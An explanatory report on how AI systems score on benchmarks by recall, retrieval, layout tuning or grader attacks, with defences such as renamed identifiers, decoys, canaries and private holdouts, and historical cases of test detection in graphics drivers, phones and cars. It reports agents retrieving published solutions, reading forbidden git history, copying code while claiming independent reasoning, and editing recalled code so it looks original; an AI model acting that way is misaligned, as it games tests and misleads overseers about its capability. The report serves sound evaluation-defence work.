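# Protecting public benchmarks against memorised solutions: randomised identifiers, decoys and private holdouts

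## How a system can pass a test by recognising it

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers, buyers and government testers use to compare systems. Anyone can read the tasks in a public benchmark, and often the solutions too, so a system may score on a task because it encountered the answer beforehand. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to an exam on which two students both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other with earlier access to the answer key. The two students cannot be told apart by their marks alone, and with AI systems, outsiders can rarely inspect the training data either. Benchmark designers respond by renaming the parts of a task that a system might recognise, planting bait and tracer values, and keeping some tasks unpublished.

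### Agents, harnesses and flags

Most of the benchmarks discussed here test agents. An agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as a shell (a command line), a browser or HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask a web server for a page). A harness is the software that starts the task, connects the agent to it, and records and scores the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls this the evaluation harness to distinguish it from the agent harness, the layer that turns a model into an agent. It calls the scoring logic the grader and the complete record of one attempt the transcript.

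Security benchmarks often take their tasks from capture-the-flag contests. *Capture the Flags* (2026) defines such a task as a program or system with a deliberately introduced weakness; exploiting it reveals a secret string, the flag. The grader compares the string the agent submits with the stored flag. This makes scoring easy and mostly unambiguous, but a matching string doesn't show how the agent obtained it.

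Publishing all this lets other laboratories rerun the tasks, find the broken ones and dispute results. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, guidance from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives two examples of the benefits. Public run logs let outsiders work out how far a loophole had affected a coding leaderboard, and CAISI's own transcript reviewers became more reliable once they had the intended solutions. It also warns that published solutions can end up in training data or within an agent's reach during a test, and suggests that developers might release them only on request.

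### Four ways to score without the skill

Recall means producing a solution learned in training instead of working it out from the task. It requires contamination, which means that benchmark tasks or solutions were in the training data. *Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that reverse-engineer software, measured recall by giving each model only a challenge's description, without the program or any tools. Claude Opus 4.7 exactly reproduced 7.4% of the flags from picoCTF, a hacking competition for students. GPT-5 reproduced none exactly but matched at least four consecutive characters in 25.9% of them. A model can match four characters by guessing a word, so exact matches are stronger evidence of recall. The percentages would fit a set of only 27 challenges, in which case 7.4% is two flags. On a second set, from the NYU competition, no model reproduced any flags. Recall seems to vary a great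 deal between benchmarks, so readers can't apply one standard discount to every public score.

Retrieval means finding an existing solution during the test, either on the web or in files left in the environment. CAISI caught GPT-5 downloading a competition walkthrough, searching the page for text in the flag's format and submitting what it found. Retrieval works even on a benchmark released after the model's training ended. The terminology is unsettled. CAISI calls retrieval "solution contamination", and Angulo and colleagues count it as one of five types of contamination, even though the solution need not have been in the training data.

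A developer can also tune a product to the benchmark's known layout. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, use "bench-maxxing" to mean fine-tuning a model on benchmark formats and test environments. They suspect, but have not tested, that a model trained on the general structure of capture-the-flag tasks would score higher even if it had seen none of the tasks themselves. An agent can also do such tuning by itself during a run. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task built on CoreWars, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer. The designers wanted one robust fighter, but the harness ran each opponent for 100 rounds in a row and preserved the fighter's memory between rounds. The agent therefore wrote a program that tried two stock strategies early on, counted the wins and stayed with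 the better one. This would fail if the opponent changed every round, and the paper proposes randomising the opponents and clearing the memory.

A system attacks the grader when it tampers with the scoring instead of changing its answer, for instance by disabling a check or crashing a server whose failure counts as success. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) sorts the weaknesses that make cheating possible into eight classes. Those in the scoring code have to be fixed in that code, because randomised identifiers and private holdouts don't remove them.

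How often each of these occurs depends heavily on what the harness permits. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a public set drawn from past hacking competitions. The models had web search and no rule against looking up answers, and in 78 of 210 passes (37.1%) they searched for published solutions or looked through the test machine for the flag. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026), a study by the security company Endor Labs, found nearly the opposite mix among agents repairing vulnerable code. Those agents were told not to search the web or use the project's version history, and recall from training accounted for 137 of 182 confirmed cases. The tasks also differ, so the contrast is suggestive at best, but a designer who shuts off the web should expect recall to make up a larger share of the remaining cases.

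### An invented web shop

In a hypothetical benchmark, the designers have built a small web shop with product pages, a basket, customer accounts, an order history and a back office for staff, and have put 100 flaws into it. Exploiting a flaw reveals a flag, and an agent's score is the number of flags it submits. The shop's code is public, and enthusiasts have posted walkthroughs for exploiting nearly all the flaws.

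A web application answers requests at routes, which are address paths such as /login. An endpoint is a route together with what it does. Suppose task 37 concerns a shop's order history, where one endpoint fails to check that an order belongs to the customer who asks for it. An agent that solves the task honestly opens the front page, creates an account, buys something and looks at how the shop displays past orders. It tests several pages that have no flaw. After about sixty requests, it notices that this endpoint never verifies ownership, guesses what that allows, tests the guess and finds the flag in another customer's order. An agent that has memorised the walkthrough sends a single request to the known route with the known input, reads the flag and earns the same one point as the honest agent.

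A careful designer would already generate a fresh flag for every installation, which defeats a model that has memorised the string. But a model that remembers the route and input can still use them, and this is hard to detect afterwards because the agent really does carry out an attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,056 recovered flags back through the transcripts. An executed attack supported 72.9% of them, reasoning that human reviewers could verify supported another 10.9%, and the remaining 16.2% had neither. In 151 of those remaining cases the flag was exposed in the environment, and only 17 involved recall or an outside source. In one of the 17, the agent could not download the program it had to analyse, declared the challenge "well-known" and wrote down the flag. But the audit credits any flag that follows a demonstrated attack,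 so the memorised solution to task 37 would probably pass as genuine, and the 17 cases are best read as a lower bound.

### The protections, on the same example

An alias is a substitute name for a route, file, variable or other identifier that leaves its function unchanged. If the designers move the order history from its published route to /harbour and update every link, an agent that explores the shop can still find it, while one that works from memory requests a page that no longer exists. Even one name can reveal information that a test is meant to hide. In *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning in games, the interface accidentally disclosed the name of the hidden scenario, and each of the 13 affected models repeated it in 20% to 62% of its final reports. The designers then masked the name.

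The recall gap is the drop in score from the original tasks to the renamed versions, minus any drop that occurs because renaming makes the tasks harder. Unfamiliar names can hinder even a solver that isn't relying on recall. *ALIAS* (2026), which tested models on writing specifications in the formal language TLA+, found that renaming lowered correctness on tasks the models had never seen, by 4.9 percentage points for a Qwen model and 1.3 for a Gemma model. In a hypothetical test on the web shop, if an agent takes 70 flags on the original and 52 on the renamed copy, and renaming lowers its score on comparable unpublished flaws by 4 flags per hundred, the recall gap is 70 − 52 − 4 = 14 flags.

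A decoy is an element that looks useful but plays no part in the intended solution, planted to see whether an agent uses it. For example, the designers might leave a plausible page at the old order-history route, with no link leading to it. An agent that goes there first has probably met the public version, provided that the route is not one any tester would guess. Agents sometimes recognise decoys. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures cheating across ten kinds of task, looked for transcripts in which the agent voiced a suspicion that its honesty was being tested. Cheating was no rarer in those transcripts, at 74.6%, than in the others, at 62.3%. An agent that suspected a test but didn't say so would be counted among the others.

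A canary is a random, unguessable value. If it appears in a system's output, the system has seen the source that contained it. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend hiding canaries where an honest solver has no reason to look. In the web shop, one canary could sit in the official walkthroughs and a different one in a configuration file that only the harness needs. Finding the first in a transcript would show that the agent had seen a walkthrough, in training or on the web, while finding the second would show that it had read the harness's files.

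A private holdout is a set of unpublished tasks that the designers use to check scores on the public ones. It might contain 25 more flaws of the same kinds. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the US standards institute NIST launched a testing programme based on this principle in 2026, initially for models that handle both images and text.

A private holdout prevents fewer leaks than designers tend to assume. Angulo and colleagues sort leaks by the remedy each one defeats, and a holdout stops only the first of their five kinds, the leak of the task itself. The designers may have copied the flaw from a published security advisory that the model may have read, in which case the task was compromised from the day they wrote it. They may have devised the flaw themselves, but somebody else discovered and published the same one before the model's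 training ended. The flaw may be new but follow a pattern so common in training data that the model need not reason about it. An agent may also find the answer during the run.

| Protection | Recall | Retrieval | Tuning to the layout | Attack on the grader | What it cannot touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Prevents use of remembered names | Hinders: walkthroughs no longer fit word for word | Hinders, if names change between runs | No effect | Recognition from page structure or wording |
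| Decoy | Detects | Detects | Detects, if the product follows the old layout | No effect | An agent that never goes near it |
| Canary | Detects | Detects | No effect | Detects only a reading of marked files | Copies without the value; an agent that never repeats it |
| Private holdout | Prevents recall of the tasks themselves | Prevents, while the tasks stay secret | Detects, if the private layout differs | No effect | Tasks with public sources; familiar patterns |
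| Closed network and cleaned files | No effect | Prevents | No effect | No effect | Whatever the model already knows; an agent that breaks out of isolation |

### When memory counts as skill

A human penetration tester who has seen a hundred shops remembers where ownership checks tend to be missing, and nobody calls that cheating. Angulo and colleagues accordingly treat prior access as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score by means other than the ability the score is supposed to show. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, similarly define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. On this view, which CAISI's *Background* sets out, the evaluator's intent determines whether the model cheated, and whether the model understood that intent is a separate question.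 If the evaluator never wrote the intent down, nobody can determine whether the model cheated.

Auditors differ on what counts as cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues count searching for a challenge's write-up, but allow reading documentation and researching a general technique. In their runs without anti-cheating instructions, removing the cheated passes cut the average score from 41.5% to 26.1%. Their scheme has no category for recall from training, so some of the remaining passes may rest on memory. Compagna counts recall as cheating because his benchmark is meant to measure reasoning from the vulnerable code at hand, though he grants that recall need not be wrong in ordinary software work.

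Whether recall should count in the web shop test depends on the claim that the designers want the score to support. If the claim is that an agent can find flaws in a shop nobody has examined, general knowledge of missing ownership checks is part of the skill, but knowledge of task 37 is not. If the claim is that an agent could break into shops running well-known software, a remembered flaw is as good as a discovered one, since a real attacker would use it, and a score taken only after renaming would understate the danger. CAISI drew on human practice when it revised its rules for a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities. Agents may download the target's source code, as human researchers often do, but may not look up analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. Human practice is a better guide for retrieval than for recall, because no human tester remembers thousands of walkthroughs,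 and a rule against looking things up does not cover what a model has already learned.

Even a clear rule against recall is hard to enforce, because only some recall leaves traces. Compagna's strongest evidence was long comments that matched the published fix word for word, including occasional typing errors, and vulnerability numbers that appeared nowhere in the task. A one-line fix offers no such evidence, because two programmers could easily write the same line independently. Designers who care about both claims can run the original shop and a renamed one and publish both scores.

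## Graphics cards, phones, compilers and cars that recognised their tests

As early as 2001, hardware reviewers were running a test and a renamed copy of it, then comparing the scores. They caught products that engineers had deliberately programmed to recognise the test, whereas a language model can learn a solution from its training data without anyone intending it. The comparison works in both cases because it measures only how much recognition adds to the score.

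### A game renamed "Quack"

A graphics driver is software that translates a game's drawing commands for the graphics card. In 2001 many reviewers ranked cards by frame rate, the number of pictures drawn per second, in the game Quake III Arena. That October the review site HardOCP accused the card maker ATI of tuning its driver to this one game. *ATI Drivers Geared For Quake 3?*, a Slashdot post by alrz1, summarised the evidence. After a small program replaced every "Quake" in the game's executable file with "Quack", the game ran about 15% slower on the same machine with the same driver.

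alrz1 saw nothing wrong with this, since Quake III was the biggest game on Windows and its players would benefit. The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (2001) also defended ATI, on the ground that every owner of the card got the same driver. It would have objected if ATI had sent reviewers a better one. But players were paying for some of the speed. Weinand, in *RADEON 8500*, reported that the older driver automatically lowered the quality of surface textures in Quake III, and that ATI removed this after harsh criticism. The renamed file proved that the driver treated the game specially, but only a look at the picture could show what the player had lost.

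### The patch for 3DMark03

Two years later the dispute moved to 3DMark03, a benchmark that draws a fixed set of game-like scenes. In the public version the camera always follows the same path, but the benchmark's maker, Futuremark, gave paying members a developer's version in which they could steer it freely. When members steered the camera off that path on an Nvidia card, they saw stars smearing across the view and a sky that ended abruptly.

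Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) explains how Nvidia's driver recognised parts of the benchmark and then did less work than it required. In one scene the driver added clipping planes, boundaries beyond which the card draws nothing, just outside the standard camera's view. In others it skipped commands to wipe the previous image, or replaced the benchmark's shaders (small programs that compute how a surface looks) with ones that needed less computation and produced a similar but not identical picture.

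Futuremark's audit counted eight detection mechanisms, triggered by the loading screen or by particular shaders. Futuremark got past them by making changes inside the benchmark. In most cases, swapping two registers, the slots in which a shader holds its values, was enough, and this changed neither the picture nor the workload. The Register described the exposure as essentially a matter of renaming the executable, but by 2003 the driver was matching on more than the file name, so the disguise had to alter those other features too.

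On the patched version, a GeForceFX 5900 Ultra fell from 5,806 points to 4,679, a drop of 19.4%. Futuremark reported the drop as 24.1%, which is how much higher the old score was than the new one. ATI's Radeon 9800 Pro lost only 1.9% on the same test system. It serves as a control, because a patch that had accidentally made the benchmark harder would probably have slowed both cards. Part of the Radeon's lost score had also depended on its driver recognising the test. Almost all of the loss came from one scene, and ATI admitted modifying its driver for the benchmark and promised to undo the changes.

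Futuremark's audit had distinguished cheating from legitimate optimisation, which makes the driver more efficient and leaves the image exactly as the developer intended. Less than two weeks later, Futuremark withdrew its accusation in a joint statement with Nvidia (The Register, 2003). Neowin's *Futuremark backs down on Nvidia cheat claims* quotes Futuremark's new position, that the driver design was "an application-specific optimisation and not a cheat". It also cites ZDNet laboratory tests in which Nvidia's latest hardware still lost 14% to 22% on the patched version, as much as before.

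According to Tom's Hardware, a later Nvidia driver reactivated the optimisations that the patch had disabled, and the 5900 Ultra's score rose 21%, from 4,729 points to 5,715. General driver improvements may explain a little of the rise, but an older GeForce 4 card gained only 2.4% from the same update. Nvidia's engineers could study Futuremark's disguised version once it had been released.

After months of talks with manufacturers, Futuremark issued guidelines that banned every optimisation specific to 3DMark and any general optimisation that changed the requested image quality. This meant it did not have to judge whether a particular shortcut was harmless. In November 2003 Futuremark (2003) released another patch and announced that its official statistics would count only scores obtained with that version and drivers it had approved.

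### Phones that sped up for named apps

In *Looking at CPU/GPU Benchmark Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*, Klug and Shimpi (2013) investigated a forum post about the Samsung phone for the review site AnandTech. They found that the international model ran its graphics processor at 532 MHz in certain benchmark apps, but at only 480 MHz in even the most demanding games. The phone also sped up for an older release of one benchmark but not for a newer one, although the benchmark's maker confirmed that the low-level tests in both were identical. It drew 13.9% more triangles per second in the older release. The reviewers also found the names of several benchmark apps and the string "BenchmarkBooster" in the phone's software.

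Samsung answered that the higher speed was also available to its browser, photo gallery, camera and video player, and that it capped certain games because long sessions could overload the phone. In *Update on GPU Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*, Shimpi and Klug (2013) found that the browser, gallery and video player never exceeded 266 MHz, and that the camera reached 532 MHz only in bursts of up to a second. They accepted the reason for capping games, since higher frequencies use disproportionately more power, but the same reason would apply to a benchmark meant to predict how games will run.

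That autumn, Ars Technica's reviewers ran the cleanest test, on the Galaxy Note 3. They took apart the benchmark Geekbench 3, changed its package name (which Android uses to identify an app) and reassembled it as "Stealthbench". The original scored about 20% higher than the renamed copy on the test that uses all processor cores. For another benchmark, Linpack, the difference was about 50%. The reviewers also recovered the list of apps that triggered the boost, all of which were benchmarks.

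TechRadar's *Samsung denies cheating Galaxy Note 3 benchmark tests* quotes Samsung's defence that the phone raises its speed for any feature that demands "substantial performance" and that the company was not trying to exaggerate results. Stealthbench is stronger evidence against this defence than the list is, because the copy demanded exactly as much performance as the original and the phone did not raise its speed for it.

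Other manufacturers did the same as Samsung. Shimpi and Klug (2013), in *They're (Almost) All Dirty*, published a table of 13 devices, eight of which gave at least one benchmark special treatment. They put the gains at 0 to 5% on their processor tests and somewhat under 10% on graphics, much less than Ars Technica had found with other apps. A disguised copy of a benchmark can easily mislead if it differs from the original in more than its name. In one of Shimpi and Klug's comparisons, a benchmark scored 4.4% higher under its known name than in a newer release with an unfamiliar one, but the two releases were also compiled with different settings, which explained part of the gap.

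Manufacturers also kept changing their lists of targets. The Galaxy S 4 in that table did not boost Geekbench 3, but *Combatting Benchmark Boosting* (2014), by Geekbench's maker Primate Labs, lists the same model among the devices that did. Primate Labs had built a detector into the app that attached a report to every uploaded result. From thousands of reports, the company identified ten Samsung and Sony devices that boosted and found that the boost arrived with Android 4.3, so a phone that passed such a check could fail it after a software update.

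Shimpi and Klug responded by running their tests under secret names. They expected that manufacturers would next try to recognise benchmarks by their code or behaviour, which a new name would not hide.

### Huawei and the private build

Futuremark's rules already forbade devices from detecting the launch of its 3DMark benchmark and altering the test in response. Futuremark removed several Samsung and HTC devices from the 3DMark rankings in 2013, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei P20 Pro and other models get delisted from benchmark app*. Buyers of the Galaxy S 4 also sued Samsung, and Digital Trends reports that the company settled for $13.4 million without admitting wrongdoing and promised not to inflate benchmark scores until 2024. Most of that sum was the estimated value of the promise, and the cash fund was $2.8 million. According to Honaker (2019), each Californian who had bought the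 phone in its first months could claim up to $10 from the fund.

The practice was back by 2018. Frumusanu and Cutress (2018), in *Huawei & Honor's Recent Benchmarking Behaviour*, tested phones from Huawei and its sister brand Honor with private builds supplied by the benchmarks' developers. On one graphics test, the Honor Play ran at 66.5 frames per second with the private build and 127.4 with the public one, while its power draw rose from 4.4 to 8.6 watts. Frumusanu, in *The Raw Benchmark Numbers*, notes that the developers kept these builds unpublished because a public one would be easy to spot. He also found that three phones with the same chip scored almost identically on the public builds, but their scores differed on the private ones because their cases shed heat differently. The boost had hidden this difference, which would matter to buyers.

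UL (2018), which had taken over Futuremark, repeated the test with a version of 3DMark that neither the public nor the manufacturers could obtain. Scores on the public app were up to 47% higher, although the tests were identical. UL concluded that the phones were recognising the app by its name, since a phone adapting to the type of work would have treated both versions alike. UL removed four models from its rankings.

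Wang Chenglu, the head of software in Huawei's consumer business, defended the company to Frumusanu and Cutress by saying that such benchmarks were drifting away from real use, that Chinese competitors published unrealistic scores, and that Huawei "cannot stay silent". In a statement to Android Authority (2018), Huawei said that its software recognises a benchmarking app and "intelligently adapts" to a performance mode. Android Authority's *HUAWEI phones delisted from 3DMark* (2018) prints a later statement describing an AI system that allocates resources according to the needs of each situation. The private build is evidence against that account, because it needed the same resources but did not get them.

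The complaint about competitors is harder to dismiss. A company that stops boosting while its rivals continue looks worse in every table of scores, and a rule against boosting helps it only if somebody catches the rivals. The high scores were also real. Frumusanu describes the boosted state as the one in which the chip reached its advertised speed, though a battery test in that state quickly set off an overheating warning. UL and Huawei agreed to let users switch on the performance mode themselves. UL's rules permit such a mode if it is off by default, so that the phone runs a benchmark as it would any other app.

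UL removed Huawei's phones from its rankings for breaking its rule. It found the violation by running a private build of the benchmark that Huawei had never seen. Unlike a private holdout, this build contained the same tests as the public one, so a difference in difficulty could not explain a gap in scores.

### Compilers and "benchmark specials"

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry consortium, publishes a set of programs called CPU 2017 for comparing processors. Testers first run the programs through a compiler, which turns source code into instructions for the processor, so a better compiler raises the same chip's score. In February 2024, ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* reported that SPEC had attached a warning to more than 2,000 published results obtained with Intel's compiler. Tom's Hardware later put the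 number at over 2,600. According to the warning, the compiler improved performance on one test, a program that transforms XML documents, "using a priori knowledge". TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* adds that SPEC will publish no more results from the affected compiler version.

The compiler was an ordinary product that anyone could use, and unlike Nvidia's shortcuts in 3DMark03, its optimisation drew no complaint that the program's output had suffered. SPEC objected because the optimisation was too narrow. Compiler writers often tune their products to well-known programs, so applying a rule of this kind means judging how many other programs would benefit. Testing a renamed copy won't show this if the compiler matches the structure of the code. A tester would have to write different programs that do similar work and see whether they speed up too.

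In 1993, a consultancy accused Oracle of adding a special kind of transaction to its database purely to raise its scores on benchmarks set by the Transaction Processing Performance Council. Oracle replied that it had followed the specification, which contained no rule against this. The council then banned "benchmark specials", meaning implementations whose main purpose is to improve benchmark results and which have no corresponding use in real applications. Its rule lists signs to look for, such as whether the vendor documents and supports the feature, whether restrictions make it impractical, and whether any customers use it. An auditor can check these without proving what the engineers intended.

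### Volkswagen's emissions software

Software can recognise an emissions test because the car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published schedule of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure to detect when a test was under way. The cars ran their full emissions controls during a test but cut them back on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

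Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable emissions equipment. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, from another manufacturer, stayed near or below the limit on most routes, so road driving alone could not explain the Volkswagen figures.

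Volkswagen blamed the high road emissions on technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and found that they still emitted too much on the road. It then tested on rollers again, this time running one section of the standard schedule repeatedly, and emissions rose as the run continued. Volkswagen admitted to the test-detecting software in September 2015, after regulators said they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

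The software responded to the pattern of the test, so renaming would have achieved nothing. California's variation worked because it changed the order of events without making the engine do anything that wasn't already in the published schedule. From 2017 the European Union required new types of car to pass both the laboratory cycle and a road test with portable equipment, in which traffic and weather make every run slightly different.

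## How answers reached systems in coding, security and browsing benchmarks

Most leaks in AI benchmarks were accidents, unlike the deliberate test detection in Nvidia's drivers and Volkswagen's cars. Designers built tasks from bug fixes that were already public, copied software projects together with their histories, or gave agents a web connection. A designer can find many of these leaks before release by checking where each task's correct answer already exists and whether the model or agent can reach it.

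Much of the evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Endor Labs sells security tools for AI-written code, Cursor sells a coding agent, and Poolside sells coding models. Cursor also prefers its own benchmark, built from non-public code, to the public ones. The companies' counts deserve some caution, although Cursor and Poolside both reported leaks that had inflated their own models' scores. Some support also comes from academic research. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a blog post about a paper by researchers at three institutions in Shanghai, reports that one of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 percentage points on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, after the researchers closed the benchmark's leaks.

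### Training data

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, became a standard measure of how well AI systems write software. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the agent a real bug report and the project's code from before the repair, and the agent has to write a fix. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and everything else still works. The reference fix is the human programmer's original repair, which is public both in the benchmark and in the project it came from.

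OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons. To check the tests, software engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Most often, the hidden tests checked for something that the task description didn't mention. One test required a new function to have a particular name, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

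The faulty tests also helped reveal recall, because a solver that isn't relying on recall is unlikely to guess a name that the task description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI, its developer, considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests needed a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had probably added this parameter around version 4.1. That information could have come from Django's release notes, so removing every copy of SWE-bench from the training data would not have removed it.

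OpenAI also tested for recall directly. It had GPT-5 question three models about every task over 15 turns, trying to make them produce details that GPT-5 had not given them. All three (a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the reference fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both from a task's identifier alone. GPT-5 could see the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

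The examples are good evidence that all three models were trained on some of the tasks. But OpenAI published no rate, and a model that can reproduce a fix when prompted doesn't necessarily use it when solving the task. The test therefore can't be used to calculate how many points to subtract from a score.

OpenAI recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of recall there, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. However, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken too.

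### How Endor Labs judged recall

Endor Labs has tried to count how often agents recall memorised solutions in actual attempts at a benchmark. It uses SusVibes, a set of 200 tasks that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from past security fixes in 108 Python projects. For each task, the researchers deleted the code affected by the fix and described the missing feature. The agent has to write the feature again without being told that the original code once had a security flaw. One set of tests checks that the new code works, and a hidden set checks for the flaw. The security score is the share of tasks on which the code passes both.

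Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, reports that Endor Labs confirmed cheating on 38 of 200 tasks when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ran in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In 33 of these, the model recalled a memorised solution. In four others it copied finished code that it found in the environment, and in one it looked up the fix in the project's version history. Endor Labs also ran the model in Cursor's agent and confirmed 29 cases of cheating, 28 of them by recall. The similar recall counts suggest that most of the recall came from the model rather than the agent software.

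Endor Labs' software flags an attempt if the code closely resembles the reference fix or passes an unusually strict test, or if the transcript contains suspicious actions. A language model then reads each flagged attempt and decides whether the agent cheated. *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) explains that on 21 of the tasks, the hidden tests check details so specific that even secure code will usually fail. One requires an exact error message, and an agent that correctly blocked the malicious input failed because it worded the message differently. Endor Labs excludes these tasks from its scores but keeps them in the runs as traps, since an agent that passes has probably seen the reference fix. Five of Fable 5's 33 recall cases were on these tasks.

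Some of the verdicts are very well supported, because coincidence cannot plausibly explain what the model wrote. In one attempt, Fable 5 read a single file and then wrote 34 lines that matched the reference fix character for character, including an oddly phrased comment. In another, it included notes on which later versions of the project had changed the function.

Other cases are much less clear. Fable 5 solved four tasks that no earlier system had solved, and on two of them its code was suspiciously close to the reference fix. Compagna leaned towards accepting both solutions, partly because the model's written reasoning showed it working them out. But written reasoning can be misleading. In another run Compagna describes, Claude Opus 4.8 read a finished implementation in an installed package, wrote that the package confirmed what it had "reasoned out independently", and then copied the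 code exactly. Nothing earlier in the transcript showed this reasoning.

An agent can write remembered code or distinctive phrases early in a run, then edit the code until the final version looks independent. Endor Labs calls this pattern "recall-then-diverge", and a reviewer who compares only the finished code with the reference fix will miss it. Compagna, in *Best in Class, Novel in Method*, reports that Endor Labs discovered it in a run of Claude Opus 5 because a strict test required a very specific error message. The edits alone don't show whether the agent was trying to hide its recall, since programmers also revise first drafts all the time.

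Endor Labs now reviews the whole sequence of edits. It measures how closely the first draft and any later draft match the reference fix, and whether the resemblance appears suddenly. It also checks whether the agent wrote a distinctive phrase before reading any file that contains it. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), which uses this method, lists 38 confirmed cases of cheating for Opus 5, 40 for Fable 5 and 17 for the newer Fable 5.1. Twelve of those 17 were recall-then-diverge.

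These verdicts can change which model comes first. Opus 5 leads Fable 5.1 on security by 46.4% to 41.3% if recalled solutions count, but trails it by 32.4% to 37.4% if they don't. A designer who relies on a review like this should find out how often it wrongly labels a solution as recalled. One way would be to run it on tasks whose fixes appeared only after the model's training ended, with the web and other sources closed off, so that any verdict of recall would be wrong.

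### Files left in the environment

Programmers usually record changes to a project with a tool called git, which stores each saved change as a commit. Anyone with the full history can read every version of the code. To build a bug-fixing task, designers copy a project and return it to the commit just before the fix. Unless they also delete the later commits, the copy still contains the fix.

Poolside found such a leak while training its Laguna M.1 model. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, report that one training run "leapt 20%" on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%. They don't specify whether this means percentage points. The new score would have put Laguna M.1 at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models, but its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. In the transcripts, the team found the agent reading the reference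 fixes in the leftover history. The run used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, so a shortcut that works can quickly become more frequent.

Someone had already reported this leak in SWE-bench Pro the year before. Adams and colleagues found the same weakness in Multi-SWE-bench. SWE-PolyBench's published environments no longer contained the history, but the code that builds them still included it, so a fresh build would bring the leak back. SWE-bench Multilingual's designers had deleted other branches of the history but left tags, which are labels on particular commits that can lead an agent to the fix.

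The most extreme case that Endor Labs found was on SusVibes, whose environments originally contained each project's full history. Although the instructions prohibited agents from inspecting it, Compagna confirmed cheating on 163 of the 200 tasks when SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, ran Claude Opus 4.6. Removing the passes on those tasks lowered the security score from 64% to 1.5%. Endor Labs then reviewed the three entries with the highest security scores on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The same correction lowered their scores from between 36.5% and 48% to between 1.5% and 5.5%.

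Endor Labs tried hiding the version history, but some agents then downloaded the repaired code from GitHub, the site that hosts many open-source projects. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code did this on 4 of the 200 tasks (2%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Cursor's agent did it on 28.5%. Endor Labs then wrote longer instructions, in which it listed the forbidden methods and warned that an automatic check would look for them. Cheating through the version history almost disappeared after that, and Compagna had seen only one case since the change, in the Fable 5 run. Endor Labs also banned recovering an existing fix by any other method, but this did not stop models from recalling fixes they had memorised.

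Installed software is an easily overlooked source of answers. In the four cases where Fable 5 copied finished code, it had found a working version of the project elsewhere in the environment. In one case, it copied a function exactly, including its error message, from a leftover build. Deleting the git history would not have removed any of these four versions.

An agent can also learn from its environment that a solution exists elsewhere. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an agent that couldn't reproduce a bug from 2019 because the program installed in its environment was newer than the fix. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug, so it started looking for the fix.

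### The open web

Jain's report for Cursor is mainly about agents that find answers online. Cursor had an auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw the task and the full transcript but not whether the run had passed. It concluded that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs. Across all 731 runs, the model found the fix on the public web in 57% and in the git history in 9%.

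Cursor then repeated the benchmark in a stricter harness that deleted the history and blocked the internet, except for package registries, where programmers get software components. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models exploit these leaks far more, though OpenAI's GPT models generally showed smaller gaps. The size of the gap also depended on the prompt, with agents trying to retrieve answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

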